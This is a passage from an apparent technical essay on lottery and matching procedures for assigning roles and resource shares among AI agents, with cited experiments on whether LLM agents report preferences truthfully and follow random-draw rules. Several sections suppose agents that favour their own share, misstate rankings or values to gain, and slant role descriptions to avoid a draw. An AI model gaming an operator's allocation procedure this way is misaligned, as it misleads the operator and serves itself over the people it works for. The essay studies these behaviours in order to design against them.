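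Payments remove this advantage. Undoing a bad draw gains the two agents 8 points between them whatever the shares are. Suppose they always split that gain equally, using payments from one to the other, and write x₁ for the coder's share and x₂ for the reviewer's. A scores 10 + x₁ if it draws the coder's role. If it draws the reviewer's role, it scores 4 + x₂ plus its half of the gain, which is 4. Its expected score is

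½(10 + x₁) + ½(8 + x₂) = 9 + ½(x₁ + x₂) = 15

for every division of the 12 units. A gains nothing by enlarging the coder's share, because it would have to pay more to get the role back after a bad draw.

This depends on B demanding adequate compensation for the coder's role. If B is a deferential model that hands over the role whenever A asks, A can commit to (12, 0) and always collect the 12 units. An operator can avoid the problem by letting agents exchange tasks but not shares. If A draws the reviewer's role with 5 units, it can swap tasks with B and code, but it keeps the 5 units. A can then predict its task but not its share. As with drawing for the shares alone, this works only if neither task depends on the share.

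Language models may also fail to find trades that would help them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had five agents, the seekers, look for partners among five others, for example as job seekers and companies, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A result was efficient if no other matching would help one seeker without hurting another. When the system paired agents at random for conversations, negotiation reached an efficient result in at most 46% of trials in any setting. Results were mostly better when the seekers chose whom to talk to, and GPT-5.2 reached 93% in one setting. Negotiating over partners is harder than swapping two roles, but an operator shouldn't assume that agents will correct a bad draw on their own.

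### Choosing in a random order

In random serial dictatorship, the draw sets the order in which agents choose. The first agent takes its favourite role, the second takes its favourite of those left, and so on. An agent's choice can't change its place in the order, so it has no reason to choose anything but its favourite remaining role.

In the example with A and B, the order makes no difference when the shares are equal, because A chooses coding and B chooses reviewing. The operator gets 17 points without knowing anything about their abilities. But A is again certain of its role and commits to a rule just short of (7, 5), as it did with unpaid swaps. The rules match because, as the economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez proved in 1998, drawing roles at random and then making every exchange the agents want gives each agent the same chance of each role as random serial dictatorship.

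In the model with independent uniform values, an agent choosing among k roles gets one worth k/(k + 1) on average. With two agents, this procedure gives an overall average of 0.58, compared with 0.5 under a random draw and 0.62 under the best assignment. With 100 agents, it gives 0.96, compared with 0.5 and 0.98, so it recovers about 95% of the loss from a random draw. This assumes that each agent prefers the roles in which it is most valuable to the operator. An agent that likes coding but does it badly will still choose it.

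Random serial dictatorship recovers much less when agents want the same things. If B were worth 8 as a coder and 7 as a reviewer, both agents would choose coding. The total would be 17 if A chose first and 12 if B did, for an average of 14.5, the same as under a plain draw. Coding matters far more to A than to B, but choosing in turn doesn't reveal how strongly an agent prefers a role. However, as long as both agents want the same role, A is again equally likely to hold either one, so the lottery protects B in exactly the cases where the procedure recovers nothing.

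### Assigning probabilities before the draw

Two other procedures first calculate each agent's chance of getting each role, then use those chances to draw an assignment. Probabilistic serial, which Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proposed in 2001, treats every role as one unit of probability. All the agents collect probability at the same speed, each from its favourite role that still has probability left, until each agent has a total of one.

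Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank four roles as coder, planner, tester, writer, while agents 3 and 4 rank them as planner, coder, writer, tester. Under random serial dictatorship, agent 1 has a 5/12 chance of coder, 1/12 of planner, 5/12 of tester and 1/12 of writer. Under probabilistic serial, agents 1 and 2 split the coder role equally and then the tester role, so each has a 1/2 chance of either. Agents 3 and 4 split planner and writer in the same way. For agent 1, switching to probabilistic serial moves a 1/12 chance from planner to coder and another 1/12 from writer to tester. Agent 1 prefers this, and the other three agents gain in the same way.

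Agents can sometimes gain by giving a false ranking. Suppose agent 1 values coding at 10, planning at 9 and testing at 0. Agent 2 ranks planning first, then coding, then testing, and agent 3 ranks planning first, then testing, then coding. If agent 1 is honest, it gets coding with probability 3/4 and testing with probability 1/4, for an expected value of 7.5. If it falsely ranks planning first, it gets planning with probability 1/3, coding with probability 1/2 and testing with probability 1/6, for an expected value of 8. The false ranking helps because agent 1 gets a share of planning before it runs out, then moves to coding while much of it is still available.

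Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser designed a market in 1979 that takes account of how strongly agents prefer each role. Every agent gets the same amount of artificial money and buys chances of roles, at prices that make demand equal supply. Consider three agents with these values:

| Agent | Coder | Planner | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 0 |

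All three agents rank the roles in the same order, so both probabilistic serial and random serial dictatorship give each agent a one-third chance of each role. The expected total is 16. The best total is 18, and any assignment reaches it if A is not the planner.

In the market, each agent has 60 tokens. A guaranteed coder's role costs 100 tokens, a guaranteed planner's role costs 80, and the tester's role is free. A spends all 60 tokens on a 60% chance of coding and takes testing for the other 40%. B and C each buy a 20% chance of coding and a 50% chance of planning, and take testing for the rest. A draw can then produce these chances. With 60% probability, A codes while B and C toss a coin for planning and testing. With 40% probability, A tests while B and C toss a coin for coding and planning. The total value is always 18. A's expected value rises from 4 to 6, and B and C still expect 6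 each.

With so few agents, the values one agent states can move the prices, so it may gain by misstating its values. The market also reveals which roles an agent is likely to get. A has a 60% chance of coding and no chance of planning. If A is risk-neutral and divides a pot of credit that is small compared with the agents' values for the roles, it attaches all the credit to the coder's role and expects to receive 60% of it, rather than the third it would expect under a plain draw.

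### Holding the draw only some of the time

An operator could hold the draw with probability q and otherwise give each agent its usual role. The agent must commit to its rule before it learns whether there will be a draw. With two agents, an agent keeps its usual role whenever there is no draw, and in half of the draws, so its probability of holding that role is

(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

In the example with A and B, the expected assignment loss is 4q. The table applies the earlier formula for unequal odds to an agent that divides a fixed sum.

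| q | Chance of usual role | Expected loss | Share of usual role, logarithmic agent | Share of usual role, more cautious agent (g = 2) | Share of usual role, risk-neutral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 1 | 87.5% | 73% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2 | 75% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 3 | 62.5% | 56% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 50% | 50% | Any split |

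For a logarithmic agent, protection and the operator's loss rise together. At q = 0.5, the agent still takes 75% for its usual role, halfway between everything and an equal split, and the operator bears half the loss. The operator does better against the more cautious agent, which moves almost three-quarters of the way to an equal split for the same half of the loss.

A risk-neutral agent writes the same rule at every q below 1. At q = 0.5, its expected share falls from 100% to 75% because it sometimes draws the empty role, but it still has reason to favour itself. If a model pursues its own share and is as close to risk-neutral as GPT-5.6 was in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, the operator loses 2 points by using a draw that doesn't change the allocation rule.

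When transferring units between roles wastes some of them, a partial lottery can lead an agent to write the same rule as a full lottery would. In the 12-unit game, a risk-neutral agent that usually holds role 2 has a q/2 chance of role 1. It switches from (0, 6) to (12, 0) once that chance exceeds one third, which happens when q is above two-thirds. A lottery with q = 0.7 is therefore enough, and where suitability matters, it reduces the expected loss from mismatched roles by 30% compared with a full lottery.

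The operator should settle on q before it sees the role descriptions. If it chooses q case by case, with fewer draws when the roles suit different agents, an agent that writes the descriptions can make its own role look more specialised to avoid a draw.

### Whether language models follow the procedures

Hoshino and colleagues also tested random serial dictatorship and several other matching procedures with their two models. Each agent had assigned preferences and could submit a true or false ranking. All the agents knew one another's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find a lie that would benefit them. Under random serial dictatorship, the agents reported truthfully 99% to 100% of the time, and the result was efficient in at least 99% of trials in every setting. In earlier experiments, people reported truthfully 40% to 60% of the time, though their instructions were different.

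The models were less reliable under top trading cycles, a procedure in which each agent points to what it wants and the system carries out every closed loop of exchanges. Reporting truthfully is the best strategy there too, but Gemini's rate of truthful reporting was mostly between 70% and 90%. In theory, a random draw followed by these exchanges gives agents the same chances as random serial dictatorship, in which agents choose in a random order. An operator can therefore use random serial dictatorship and avoid the more confusing procedure.

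The Boston procedure fills places with first-choice applicants before it considers anyone's second choice. Many agents misreported their preferences under this procedure, often to their own benefit. An operator who uses it to satisfy as many first choices as possible can expect agents to do the same.

The agents sometimes named a procedure or its best strategy in their reasoning unprompted, so their honesty may come partly from training on text about these procedures. They also had not set the shares attached to the options. The results suggest that models will choose honestly from a set of roles, but not that they will define the roles and shares impartially beforehand.

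Some procedures require each agent to act on its own random number. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, gave groups of four agents that could not communicate a target that one third should take part in an activity. When each agent had a private random number, agents from all three models took part exactly when their number was below one third, in all 768 answers. When the agents in a group shared one random identifier instead, 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups chose unanimously. The agents had treated the identifier as a draw, so they all got the same result.

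Whether models follow an explicit rule for using a random number depends on the model and on how complete the rule is. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one job to submit to one of two servers. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. All nine agents often chose A, which left both places on B unused. A complete rule sent agents with a random number below 0.22 to B and the rest to A. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 followed it exactly and finished an average of 7.46 jobs out of a possible eight.

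A partial rule sent agents with low numbers to B and left the others free to choose. It raised Haiku's average from 6 to 7.33 jobs but lowered GPT-6 Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because more than half of Luna's free agents went to B too. Luna did no better under the complete rule than under the partial one. An operator who wants a draw to decide roles should therefore specify a role for every possible result and check that the model follows the rule.

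These agents gave up little by following the complete rule. It sent each of them to A with a probability of 0.78, close to the 0.81 at which both servers offer the same chance of success. A model that complies under those conditions might still not comply when a draw gives it a much worse role.

When agents draw separately, too many of them may draw the same role and leave another unfilled, even if they all comply with the result. Two agents that each toss a coin to choose between coder and reviewer will choose the same role half the time. A role lottery should use one central draw that gives every role to exactly one agent.
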